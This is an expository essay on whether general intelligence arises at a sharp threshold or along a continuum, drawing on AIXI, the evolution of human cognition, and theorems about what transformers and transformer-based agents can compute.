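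No computer can run AIXI, because running it would require knowing what every program will do, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps for every action. With l at 1,000, about the length of a sentence or two of text, 2^l is about 10^301, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Joel Veness, Hutter and others later built a much cruder approximation that learned small games, including tic-tac-toe against an opponent moving at random. It had to discover the rules from its rewards and penalties, which took a great many moves, whereas the person in Ruthenis's example needs only an hour's thought.

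cfoster0 cites AIXI and its approximations as evidence that fully general planning brings little improvement in practice compared with other advances. This does not refute Ruthenis, who quotes a remark about AIXI to make a similar point against language models, that a method can be universal in theory and still need a computer bigger than the universe. But it shows that his two parts are not enough. The planner must also be efficient, and he does describe general intelligence as something that "quickly" finds good ways of acting in a new environment. Speed comes in degrees. To save the threshold, he would have to show that some particular mechanism makes planning suddenly far cheaper across very different subjects.

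### The Legg–Hutter measure

AIXI also marks the top of a graded scale, the measure of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg in 2007. Its full form specifies the weights that the earlier formula left open:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates environment μ. V is the agent's expected reward, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. If an agent's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in an environment with a 10-bit program, its score rises by 0.4/1,024, or about 0.0004. The same improvement in an environment with a 20-bit program adds only about 0.0000004.

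By construction, AIXI gets the highest possible score. The measure shows that people can treat generality as a quantity without contradiction, but not that real systems will move along the scale smoothly. A thermometer's scale is also continuous, yet water has a boiling point. If training produced Ruthenis's mechanism inside a network, the network's score could jump suddenly.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an oddly chosen language can give a very poor agent a score close to the maximum. The measure is therefore more useful as a definition of what a degree of generality could mean than as a test of which view fits today's AI.

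### Can universality be binary if its causes are gradual?

Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but expected no jump in ability when a system reaches it. On this view, the rules of thumb a system learns become steadily more complex and general, and the system counts as universal once they pass some level. Systems just below and just above that level would be similar. The commenter thought current language models might already be above it.

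Ruthenis answered that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Before becoming universal, a system has to refine its methods through outside feedback, such as experiments or further training. Afterwards, it can build new abstractions on earlier ones by thought alone, so each gain in ability helps produce the next. The commenter agreed that such a feedback loop might have a threshold, but saw no reason to expect it to be much stronger than existing loops, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI. The commenter also noted that the discussion had shifted from a jump in ability to a jump in how fast ability grows, though a large enough jump in growth rate would have much the same implications.

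In defense of a strong loop, Ruthenis suggested that existing scientific data may be enough to reveal many unnoticed laws and techniques. A system that could find them by thinking would not have to wait for experiments. He cited AI programs that predict how proteins fold better than any hand-designed method. These programs show that existing data can contain undiscovered solutions, but they were narrow, so they also show that finding such solutions does not always take general intelligence.

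Another suggestion in the same discussion was to model progress as a sum in which each term is r times the previous one. If the first term is a, the total is a/(1 − r), which is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. At r = 1 the sum grows without limit. This model has the same kind of threshold as the nuclear reaction described earlier, but the total rises steeply before r reaches 1. If intelligence behaved like this, a system just below the threshold would already be remarkable, contrary to Ruthenis's claim that systems without the mechanism are fundamentally lesser.

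### How Ruthenis's view has changed

In 2023 Ruthenis had strong theoretical reasons to think that language models were not general, but he said some of their output made him nervous and outsiders could not be sure. By March 2025 he was more confident. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that language models contain no seed of generality, because if they did, even the simple agent programs of early 2023 would have brought it out. In his view, they are competent only at problems whose solutions are in the training data, and at problems very similar to those. He expected another approach to produce AGI, probably in the 2030s.

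In a September 2025 comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), he wrote that he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He had been using them for mathematical research and coding, and found that they understood less than he had expected. He denied that their algorithms were on any "sliding scale" leading to general intelligence.

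But he now allowed that they might transform the world without it. He asked readers to imagine an infinitely large flowchart that lists what a general intelligence would do after every possible series of observations. The flowchart would behave exactly like a general intelligence but work differently inside. A finite flowchart could only approximate this behavior, and would get rapidly worse as it shrank. He saw similar approximations in Cyc, a project whose staff entered some 30 million facts and rules by hand in the hope that the program would eventually start learning by itself, and in language models, whose developers pay experts to write examples. He gave language models about a 20 percent chance of leading to transformative technology or catastrophe.

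This gives up part of the 2023 position, which was that systems without general intelligence would lack transformative abilities. The remaining claim is mainly about what happens inside the system and how much computing power an imitation needs to match general intelligence. If a large enough collection of fixed skills can do whatever a general mind does, good performance no longer shows that a system has crossed the threshold.

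Later events have weakened his case against language models. In 2023 he counted their lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence against them. *A Bear Case* predicts that longer chains of thought will probably not solve mathematics, and concedes that if mathematics is solved, its other predictions may be invalid. Mathematics as a whole is not solved, but Williams recounts that Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which counts against the case. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before November 2026, so the training data contained no proof of it, and it is hard to see the hypothesis as very close to a problem whose solution was in the data.

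### What each side expects to observe

cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if there were no threshold. He said that animals' minds would be more varied and that people would generalize less well. We might see octopuses regularly carry out some series of actions that benefited them, and be fundamentally unable to understand how it worked. Parts of nature would be just as baffling. Since people can work out what any animal is doing and have found nothing that they cannot model, he concludes that human intelligence is fully general.

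cfoster0 expects the same observations without a threshold. Everything that works reliably does so through some lawful process, and people can uncover such processes bit by bit. The behavior of animals and of the universe was once as incomprehensible to humans as to any other species, and became less so as generations pooled what they had learned. Another reader added that being smarter than an octopus does not put humans at a ceiling. We also could not easily recognize a process that was beyond us, because it might look like random noise or like a problem that nobody has solved yet.

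cfoster0 expects AI engineers to keep achieving, piece by piece, abilities that seemed to require a general mind. A reader who agreed predicted that a good test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, would show a modest but steadily rising amount in language models. Ruthenis expects AI systems to show little outward sign of the mechanism while it forms, then to improve steeply and succeed in areas far from anything in their training data.

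He would accept the invention of a whole new field of science as proof. For a less demanding test, he considered training a model only on what people knew up to some date and seeing whether it could make the discoveries that came next. If those discoveries cover a short period, the model might succeed just by combining known ideas that no single person had brought together. If they cover a long one, say from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too, although he counts nearly all of them as generally intelligent. He thought some period in between might work, but did not know how to choose it.

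## Did human intelligence arise in a jump?

Humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence, so both sides appeal to human origins. Deutsch thinks human universality came all at once. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds was "one of degree and not of kind", and most researchers who compare species have agreed with him. A wide gap between humans and the animals alive today would not prove that there was a jump, because the species in between may have died out.

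### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human and animal minds differ in kind. They accept that animals are good at learning how things look and which things go together, but think that only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. They attribute analogy, logic and reasoning about invisible causes, such as forces and other people's beliefs, partly to this ability.

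Some animals pass tests that seem to require a concept of sameness. In one test, an animal that sees the pair AA must choose BB over CD, and an animal that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any such concept, by judging how varied each display is. They cite an experiment in which Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons matched, but fell to chance when they differed.

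Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this pattern. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂ n bits, which is 4 for 16 icons and 1 for two, while a display of identical icons has 0. An animal that has learned to tell 4 bits from 0 may find it hard to tell 1 from 0, but most people call a display different if any of its icons differ. Two baboons are a tiny sample, but it is hard to see why they would fail in this lopsided way if they had the human concept.

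*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) replied that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead to relational thought in humans, and that giving animals those experiences might improve their relational thinking. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) asked whether external symbols produce the gap. Chimpanzees handle relations between relations better once they have tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues could answer that a token turns a relation into a visible object, so the chimpanzee only has to match tokens. But words may help people in much the same way, and children under four also need labels to pass some of these tests.

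*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), another reply, attributes the apparent break to the extinction of all closely related hominids. Penn and colleagues hold that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. Their evidence is about how wide the gap is now, so it doesn't show how quickly our ancestors crossed it.

### One operation for language

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks a crucial step was sudden. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which he co-wrote, reduces the grammar of human language to an operation called Merge, which takes two items and makes a set of them. Merging "the" and "apples" gives {the, apples}, and merging "ate" with the result gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Because Merge can work on its own output, there is no longest sentence, much as Deutsch's universal number systems have no largest number.

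Bolhuis and colleagues call the origin of language a "single, rapid, emergent event". Their evidence is that the earliest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, are only about 100,000 years old, and that language ability seems not to have changed since. For example, a child from England who grew up in northern Alaska would learn the local language as easily as any other child there.

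Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, object that an operation can be indivisible in theory without coming from a single genetic change. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, accept this in general and agree that many steps came before Merge. They insist only that Merge had no partial form, since a mind either can form sets from any two items or cannot. If so, Merge could have taken many small changes to build and still not worked until the last one.

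de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the strongest version of the idea, that one mutation brought Merge and a huge advantage with it. Let s be the advantage, so that s = 1 means twice as many offspring. In their model, the chance that a mutation spreads from one person to the whole population is roughly

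1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

which is 49 percent for s = 1 and 9 percent for s = 0.1. Large mutations therefore spread more easily, but they are also far rarer. The chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of at least s is e^(−30s), or about 1 in 20 for s = 0.1 and 1 in 10 trillion for s = 1.

De Boer and colleagues simulated populations that accumulated mutations until the total advantage reached 1. This always took several steps, and almost every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. The figure of 30 is based on data from viruses, which may be a poor guide to humans, though the researchers chose it to favor large mutations. Their result makes a single giant improvement very unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a mutation that completed Merge and gave its first carrier only a modest advantage.

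Researchers still disagree about whether Merge is unique to humans. Suzuki and Matsumoto reported a simple form of it in Japanese tits, birds that combine two calls into one message. *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations* (Beckers, Huybregts and colleagues, 2024) replies that the birds may merely be responding differently to different sounds.

*What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, rejects single-cause explanations of language. Language draws on many abilities, and some are much older than our species. The ability to learn new sounds by listening, for example, also evolved in some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants. Arnon and colleagues think that parts of language may have developed over hundreds of thousands of years, and that perhaps only the combination is unique to humans. This weakens the argument that there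 was no time for gradual change, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a threshold that depends on a mixture of abilities.

### More of the same capacity

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) make the most direct case that human and animal intelligence differ in degree. They argue that human brains differ mainly in how much information they can store and pass between memory, attention and learning in a given time. As evidence, they cite large differences even on simple tasks that don't involve language or social life. In one task, the subject sees three objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800. Children aged three to five took 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds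 took 96.

More capacity can make new kinds of thought possible. Someone who can remember only three letters cannot notice that ABAB repeats a pair, because the second pair is not complete until the fourth letter. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to find the shortest rule that would produce each possible sequence. For sequences of up to about four or five items, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorize them. Some longer sequences had rules shorter than themselves, so a learner could find a pattern in them.

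They also cite a theorem about computers whose memory can grow with the length n of the input. If the memory grows more slowly than log(log n), the computer can recognize only the patterns that one with fixed memory can, so it cannot do the bracket matching described earlier. If the memory grows at least that fast, the computer can recognize new kinds of pattern. This is a true threshold, like the critical point in a nuclear reaction. But the theorem concerns how memory grows as inputs get longer, so it doesn't give a number of neurons at which a brain would become general.

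The four-item limit cannot be the whole explanation, because baboons remember sequences of four better than chance, and trained chimpanzees come close to human performance with five numerals flashed on a screen. Cantlon and Piantadosi would say that reasoning about four items takes more capacity than holding them in mind. This is plausible but makes the theory harder to test until someone can measure capacity independently, which they admit is difficult.

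Biology gives some support to the view that human intelligence arose gradually. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (2025) reviews differences in how human neurons develop and work, and finds none that occurs only in humans. But *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that animals have different amounts of one general intelligence. Bees, crows and apes may have evolved different abilities for different lives. If so, there is no single scale of intelligence, though human generality could still have grown gradually as our ancestors added abilities.

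### Apes and toddlers

If humans simply had more general capacity, they should do better at everything. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same set of tests. The physical tests involved space, quantities and causes. The social tests involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

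| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The children did no better overall than chimpanzees in the physical tests, but scored about twice as high in the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of human thinking from their culture.

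They also mention the possibility that what is special about humans is an understanding of unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, which is close to what Penn and colleagues propose. The children did better than the apes in the physical tests where they had to infer a hidden cause before acting, such as using a rattle to work out which cup held the reward. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the decisive growth in capacity comes between three and five, so a test at two and a half may be too early to detect it. But they then need another explanation for the large difference in social skills already present at that age.

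*Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that a difference in how fast infants learn to move could have large effects on how they think. A young chimpanzee can move about and explore by itself, but a human baby is curious long before it can crawl, so it spends months watching the people who care for it. This may direct humans toward learning from others for life.

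### How culture magnifies small differences

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that human brilliance comes mainly from sharing information across communities and generations (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). On this account, no individual was clever enough to invent a kayak or a calculus textbook from nothing. People inherit thousands of solutions, improve a few and pass them on.

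Whether a skill survives can depend heavily on how accurately it is copied. Suppose a skill has several steps, a learner must get every step right, and the skill survives if at least one of 50 young members of a group learns it. The table compares a species that copies each step correctly 70 percent of the time with one that does so 90 percent of the time.

| Steps in the skill | Chance of survival at 70% accuracy | Chance of survival at 90% accuracy |
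|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 4% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 52% |

The two species perform similarly on three-step skills. But 20-step skills last for many generations in one species and almost always vanish within a generation in the other, so only one species can build on them. These numbers are only illustrative, because real learners can practice and correct mistakes, but an experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite shows a similar pattern. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children learned the three-stage solution.

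Group size also matters. With 500 learners instead of 50, the more accurate species would keep a 40-step skill more than 99.9 percent of the time. Institutions can help too. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) gives legal, political and scientific institutions as examples of how culture helps groups reach better decisions. Culture can also affect genetic evolution. Arnon and colleagues describe a cycle in which more complex communication favors brains that are better at learning it, and those brains make still more complex communication possible.

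If this explanation is right, much of what looks like a jump in intelligence was a jump in accumulated knowledge. Penn and colleagues disagree because they think language and culture cannot fully explain the gap. Both views could be partly right, since a group cannot accumulate ideas its members cannot learn.

### Old brains and recent cities

Anatomically modern humans appeared around 200,000 years ago, by the dates Bolhuis and colleagues use. The first beads came about 100,000 years later, and cities and writing only within the last 10,000 years. Supporters of the threshold view can say that people acquired the general mechanism early but needed a long time to create knowledge with it. Deutsch describes similar delays in the history of numerals. Supporters of the continuum view can say that achievement grew rapidly while brains stayed much the same, so this growth is not evidence of a new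 mental mechanism.

Recent work suggests that the delay had more to do with accumulation than with ability arriving late. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyzes sequences of marks that hunter-gatherers made in central Europe more than 40,000 years ago. The sequences could encode roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that people in Mesopotamia used some 35,000 years later. The marks may have recorded very different things from protocuneiform, but the comparison suggests that their makers had the mental capacity for such a system.

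That finding doesn't favor either view about how the capacity itself arose. To settle that, researchers would need to know how well earlier hominids could reason and talk, but neither ability leaves a direct trace in fossils. Average brain size in our genus rose over about two million years, but Bolhuis and colleagues caution that this smooth rise combines several separate lineages, and that one can't tell from brain size whether a species had language.

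### What carries over to artificial systems

General intelligence arose in humans without anyone designing it. Cantlon and Piantadosi see a parallel in AI, where engineers once built specialized knowledge into programs for chess, speech and vision, and later did better with simpler, larger systems that learned from data. If greater capacity was enough to produce general intelligence in humans, it might also be enough in AI. But the human case is a single example whose intermediate stages are missing, and engineers cannot infer from it how much capacity is enough or whether ability rises steeply near that point.

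The long wait for civilization does not mean that AI would also be slow to use a new general ability. Early humans had to create their culture, whereas a language model learns from an enormous written record of human culture before anyone uses the model. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly. This supports Ruthenis's worry that a new mechanism could draw on a great deal of existing knowledge. Learning so much from people also makes a model's breadth harder to interpret, because the model can do many things that it could never have worked out for itself.

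## What can a transformer compute in principle?

Deutsch and Ruthenis both model general intelligence on Turing-completeness, and Hassabis describes today's AI models as roughly Turing machines. Theorists have shown that whether a transformer is Turing-complete depends on how much text it writes before it answers, how precisely it stores numbers, and what happens to text that no longer fits in its context window. Their theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right weights, not whether training would find those weights.

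### Four classes of problem

Theorists often compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that turns a string of 0s and 1s into a yes or a no. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with a circuit for each length n and ask how the depth and the number of gates grow with n.

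| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does the string contain a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Does it contain more 1s than 0s? |
| LOGSPACE | A Turing machine whose working memory grows only as log n | If every page has one link, does following the links from page A lead to page B? |
| PTIME | A Turing machine whose running time grows as a polynomial, such as n² or n³ | What does a given circuit output? |

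In AC0 and TC0, the number of gates can also grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. Without that restriction, the limit on depth would hardly matter. For example, a shallow circuit could decide whether most of 100 inputs are 1 with one AND gate for each set of 51 inputs and an OR gate to combine the results, but it would need about 10^29 AND gates.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, notes that only TC0 is provably larger than the class before it, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. Theorists believe that PTIME is much larger than TC0, but at the time of the survey nobody had proved that the two differ.

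Such questions may not stay open for long. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about circuits that add and multiply, and that the two companies had recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which many theorists had expected to be true. Expert agreement about which problems are hard is good evidence, but it can be wrong.

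### Why a single pass stays in TC0

The main operation in a transformer layer is attention. For each position in the text, the layer gives every token it can see a score s, and turns the scores into weights with a formula known as softmax:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The layer then takes a weighted average of the tokens' lists of numbers, and a small network processes the result at each position.

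All positions go through these calculations at the same time. Fixed-depth circuits can do the multiplications, and with majority gates they can also average n numbers. If a layer needs 20 levels of gates, a model with 100 layers needs 2,000, whether the input has ten tokens or ten million. A longer input requires more gates but no more depth, so a single pass can only solve problems in TC0.

The argument assumes log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each stored number grows in proportion to log n. That is roughly 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million, enough to represent an attention weight as small as 1/n. With a fixed number of bits, a model cannot spread its attention evenly over an ever longer text, because the weights eventually round to zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a single pass with such a model can solve only problems in AC0.

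### Tracking five cups

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups two at a time. The cups start in the order A, B, C, D, E. A model with a chain of thought can write down the new order after each swap:

| Positions swapped | New order |
|---|---|
| – | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

A ball under cup A ends up in position 4. Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so each one is easy to produce, and a thousand swaps take a thousand rows.

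In a single pass the model cannot write any rows, but it can combine swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together exchange position 1 with 3 and 2 with 5. The last two exchange 3 with 4 and 1 with 2. Combining these results shows that a cup from position 1 goes to 3 and then to 4. This takes two rounds instead of four. Each round halves the number of pieces, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. If every round needs a layer, a long enough sequence of swaps will need more layers than any fixed number.

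Nobody knows how to avoid this with a polynomial number of gates. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five items through arbitrary rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that lies between TC0 and LOGSPACE. NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth grows as log n. If one pass of a log-precision transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most theorists doubt. Four cups are easier because their rearrangements break into simpler parts that a TC0 circuit can handle. So there is probably a sharp threshold between four cups and five, although the two tasks would seem like much the same kind of problem to people.

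The line matters only for very long inputs. If one layer is enough for each round, 60 layers could track about 10^18 swaps. The theorem therefore does not predict that any particular model will fail at 20 swaps, or even at 1,000.

### How power grows with the chain of thought

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect theorems on how much a transformer gains from writing before it answers.

| Tokens written | Example for an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
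|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 (for n²) | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The results for linear and polynomial chains assume log precision and idealized attention that divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens.

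A logarithmic chain adds little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. If the model has two symbols to choose from, there are only 1,024 chains of ten tokens, and the circuit can check them all side by side and keep the one the transformer would have written. With a thousand tokens there are about 10^301 chains, which is too many to check this way.

Transformers can provably solve more problems with a polynomial chain of thought than with a linear one. A linear chain cannot solve any problem that needs more than quadratic time, and mathematicians proved in the 1960s that a Turing machine can solve some problems in cubic time but not in quadratic time. By the same reasoning, for any particular polynomial length, some problems in PTIME need a longer chain. There are therefore endlessly many levels of computational power between a single pass and a universal machine, and a model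 reaches higher levels by writing more.

### Using text as a tape

A Turing machine overwrites the symbols on its tape, but a transformer can only add to the end of its text. The standard solution is for the transformer to keep a log of the machine's steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes how Pérez and colleagues had the transformer take one writing step for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved.

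To continue, the model must know which symbol is now under the head. It can find out in three steps:

1. Add up all the moves so far to get the head's position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there.

For example, suppose the head starts on square 0. The machine writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is on square 1. It was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote Y, so the machine now reads Y. If the head had never visited the square, the model would read the square's symbol from the original input instead. The machine's rules then determine the next entry in the log.

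This method never erases anything. If a machine runs for a billion steps on only 100 squares of tape, the transformer still needs a log with a billion entries and has to search all of it.

### Is one fixed transformer Turing-complete?

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of this kind do not show that a real language model is Turing-complete. A real model has fixed weights, stores numbers with a fixed number of digits and has a fixed context window, which is the number of tokens it can read at once. The proofs usually let the window, the number of digits or both grow with the input, so in effect they use a different model for each input length, just as a circuit family has a different circuit for each length. These results are still useful for showing how much of each resource a computation needs.

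Two recent papers appear to contradict each other on whether transformers are Turing-complete. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove that softmax transformers are Turing-complete when they write a chain of thought. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single fixed transformer is not Turing-complete if its numbers have fixed precision, or if it must score each token it writes above the runner-up by a fixed margin.

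Softmax gives every token some weight, which makes it hard to pick out one entry in a long log. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the transformer simulate a counter machine, which has a finite list of rules and a few counters it can raise, lower and compare with zero. With enough time, counter machines can compute anything Turing machines can. Softmax is good at counting because equal weights give the proportion of tokens of each kind. Each token in the chain of thought names the rule the machine has just applied, so the model can work out a counter's value from its starting value and the number of times each rule appears.

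For instance, a machine can test whether a text contains an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2 from their count. If there are six, the counter is 6 − 2k after k tokens and reaches zero after three, so the machine accepts the text. If there are seven, the counter eventually goes from 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the machine rejects the text.

Counts alone don't record the order of the letters. To recover the order, the transformer also needs information about the distance between tokens, and it pads its text until the length encodes the input. For the word "aba", the text first grows to 21 tokens, which is 10101 in binary. The last three digits, 101, mark the places of the a's. The text then grows to 50 tokens, or 110010, whose last three digits, 010, mark the place of the b. This method is enough for a proof but impractical, since an input of 50 letters would need more than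 two quadrillion tokens of padding.

**Fixed precision.** Qiao and colleagues show that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of digits cannot correctly compute every sum of the form 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Rounded numbers can take only finitely many values, so the signals that encode each token's position eventually repeat. Once the text contains enough identical tokens, adding another full cycle of them no longer changes any later calculation. The model then writes the same chain of thought, and gives the same answer, for two sums with different totals.

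This proof is also about extremely long inputs. If the model keeps four decimal places, the proof guarantees a failure only after more than 100 million repetitions for each layer. Models may fail much sooner for other reasons.

*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) finds even stricter limits for an older design, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. With fixed precision and no information about position, such a transformer can tell whether an input contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. If its output never ends, the output eventually repeats in a loop.

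**A fixed margin.** Unlimited precision does not solve the whole problem. Suppose someone changes one token in a text of n tokens, other than the last. Qiao and colleagues prove that the scores a transformer with L layers gives to possible next tokens change by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the model but not on the text. If attention scores stay within fixed limits, no token can receive much more than a 1/n share of the attention. The first layer therefore passes on at most about 1/n of the change. Later layers also pick up traces of it that have spread to other positions, and each adds a factor of ln n. The researchers built transformers that reach this limit, apart from the constant, so the formula cannot be improved much.

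Changing one digit in a long sum should change the answer. But if the bound is small compared with the required margin, the model chooses the same next token for both versions. The two texts still differ in only one place after that token is added, so the model goes on to write the same chain of thought and give the same answer for both sums. A fixed transformer with a fixed margin therefore cannot do arithmetic at every length. Without a margin, a tiny difference could still decide the choice, but a model that picks tokens partly at random would often pick the wrong one.

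With two layers and C = 1, the limit is 0.007 for 1,000 tokens and 0.000014 for a million. But with 30 layers, the formula raises ln n to the 29th power, which keeps the limit above 1 for every length from three tokens to about 10^62. The limit therefore rules out nothing for a deep model at any length people could use.

The two results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by log n, which lets the model focus more sharply as the text grows. Suppose one token matters and its score is 10 points above each of n others. It gets about 22,000 times the weight of any one of them, which is enough to outweigh them all combined in a short text but not in a long one. The table compares this fixed lead with one that grows as 2 ln n.

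| Other tokens | Share of attention with a lead of 10 | Share with a lead of 2 ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.002% | over 99.9999% |

The transformers that Jiang and colleagues use also contain units that switch from 0 to 1 at an exact point, so they can turn an arbitrarily small difference into a large one. The bound on sensitivity does not cover this design, because it assumes that components respond smoothly and that attention has fixed limits. The result for fixed precision does not cover it either, because these transformers do not round the numbers they calculate.

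Qiao and colleagues classify the result as needing a new model for each length, while Jiang and colleagues say one model handles all lengths. Each description is partly right. The weights stay the same, but the multiplier and the number of digits grow with the text, so no fixed hardware could run the model on every input. Neither paper explains the disagreement this way.

It is still unknown whether a standard transformer with unlimited precision and no required margin can be Turing-complete. Qiao and colleagues prove that random training would produce one with probability zero if there are only a limited number of acceptable ways to write out each solution. This doesn't rule out such a transformer, because events with probability zero can still happen. A dart thrown at random, for example, always hits some exact point, even though the probability of hitting any given point is zero. The researchers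 also acknowledge that their argument fails on a real computer, where the number of possible weight settings is finite.

### Adding an outside memory

Fixed-precision transformers do become Turing-complete as part of an agent. In the construction by Qiao and colleagues, the agent stores the tape in an outside memory and repeats a short cycle:

1. A transformer checks whether the machine has halted.
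2. A search tool fetches the piece of tape around the head.
3. A transformer works out the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
4. A replacement tool puts the result back into the memory.

Each cycle carries out one step of the Turing machine. The same transformer can do both jobs, and the tools are the same for every machine. The transformer that works out the next step sees only a few tokens, however long the tape gets, so it avoids the problems with long inputs. Its task is so simple that a table with one row for each combination of state and symbol could replace it, and the agent would still be Turing-complete.

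How a system handles text that is too long for its context window can matter more than the transformer itself. Cui and colleagues compare several ways of handling such text for a model with a fixed window and fixed precision.

| How the system handles long text | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary | At most that of a machine with fixed memory |
| Removes one token from the front of the text and adds one at the end | A Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
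| Removes one token and can add two | Turing-complete |
| Reads and writes an outside memory | Turing-complete |

A system that only summarizes cannot check whether a very long word reads the same in both directions, because the summary has no room for all the letters. A system that removes one token and adds one at each step can never lengthen its text, but adding two gives it as much room as it needs. Cui and colleagues show that a transformer reading two tokens at a time is enough for the second row.

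Summarizing earlier text limits a model to fixed memory, but a machine with fixed memory can still be enormously complex. A window of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can hold about 10^4,699 different texts. Coding agents such as Claude Code summarize earlier text, but they can also save files, so the whole agent belongs in the last row.

### Tests on real models
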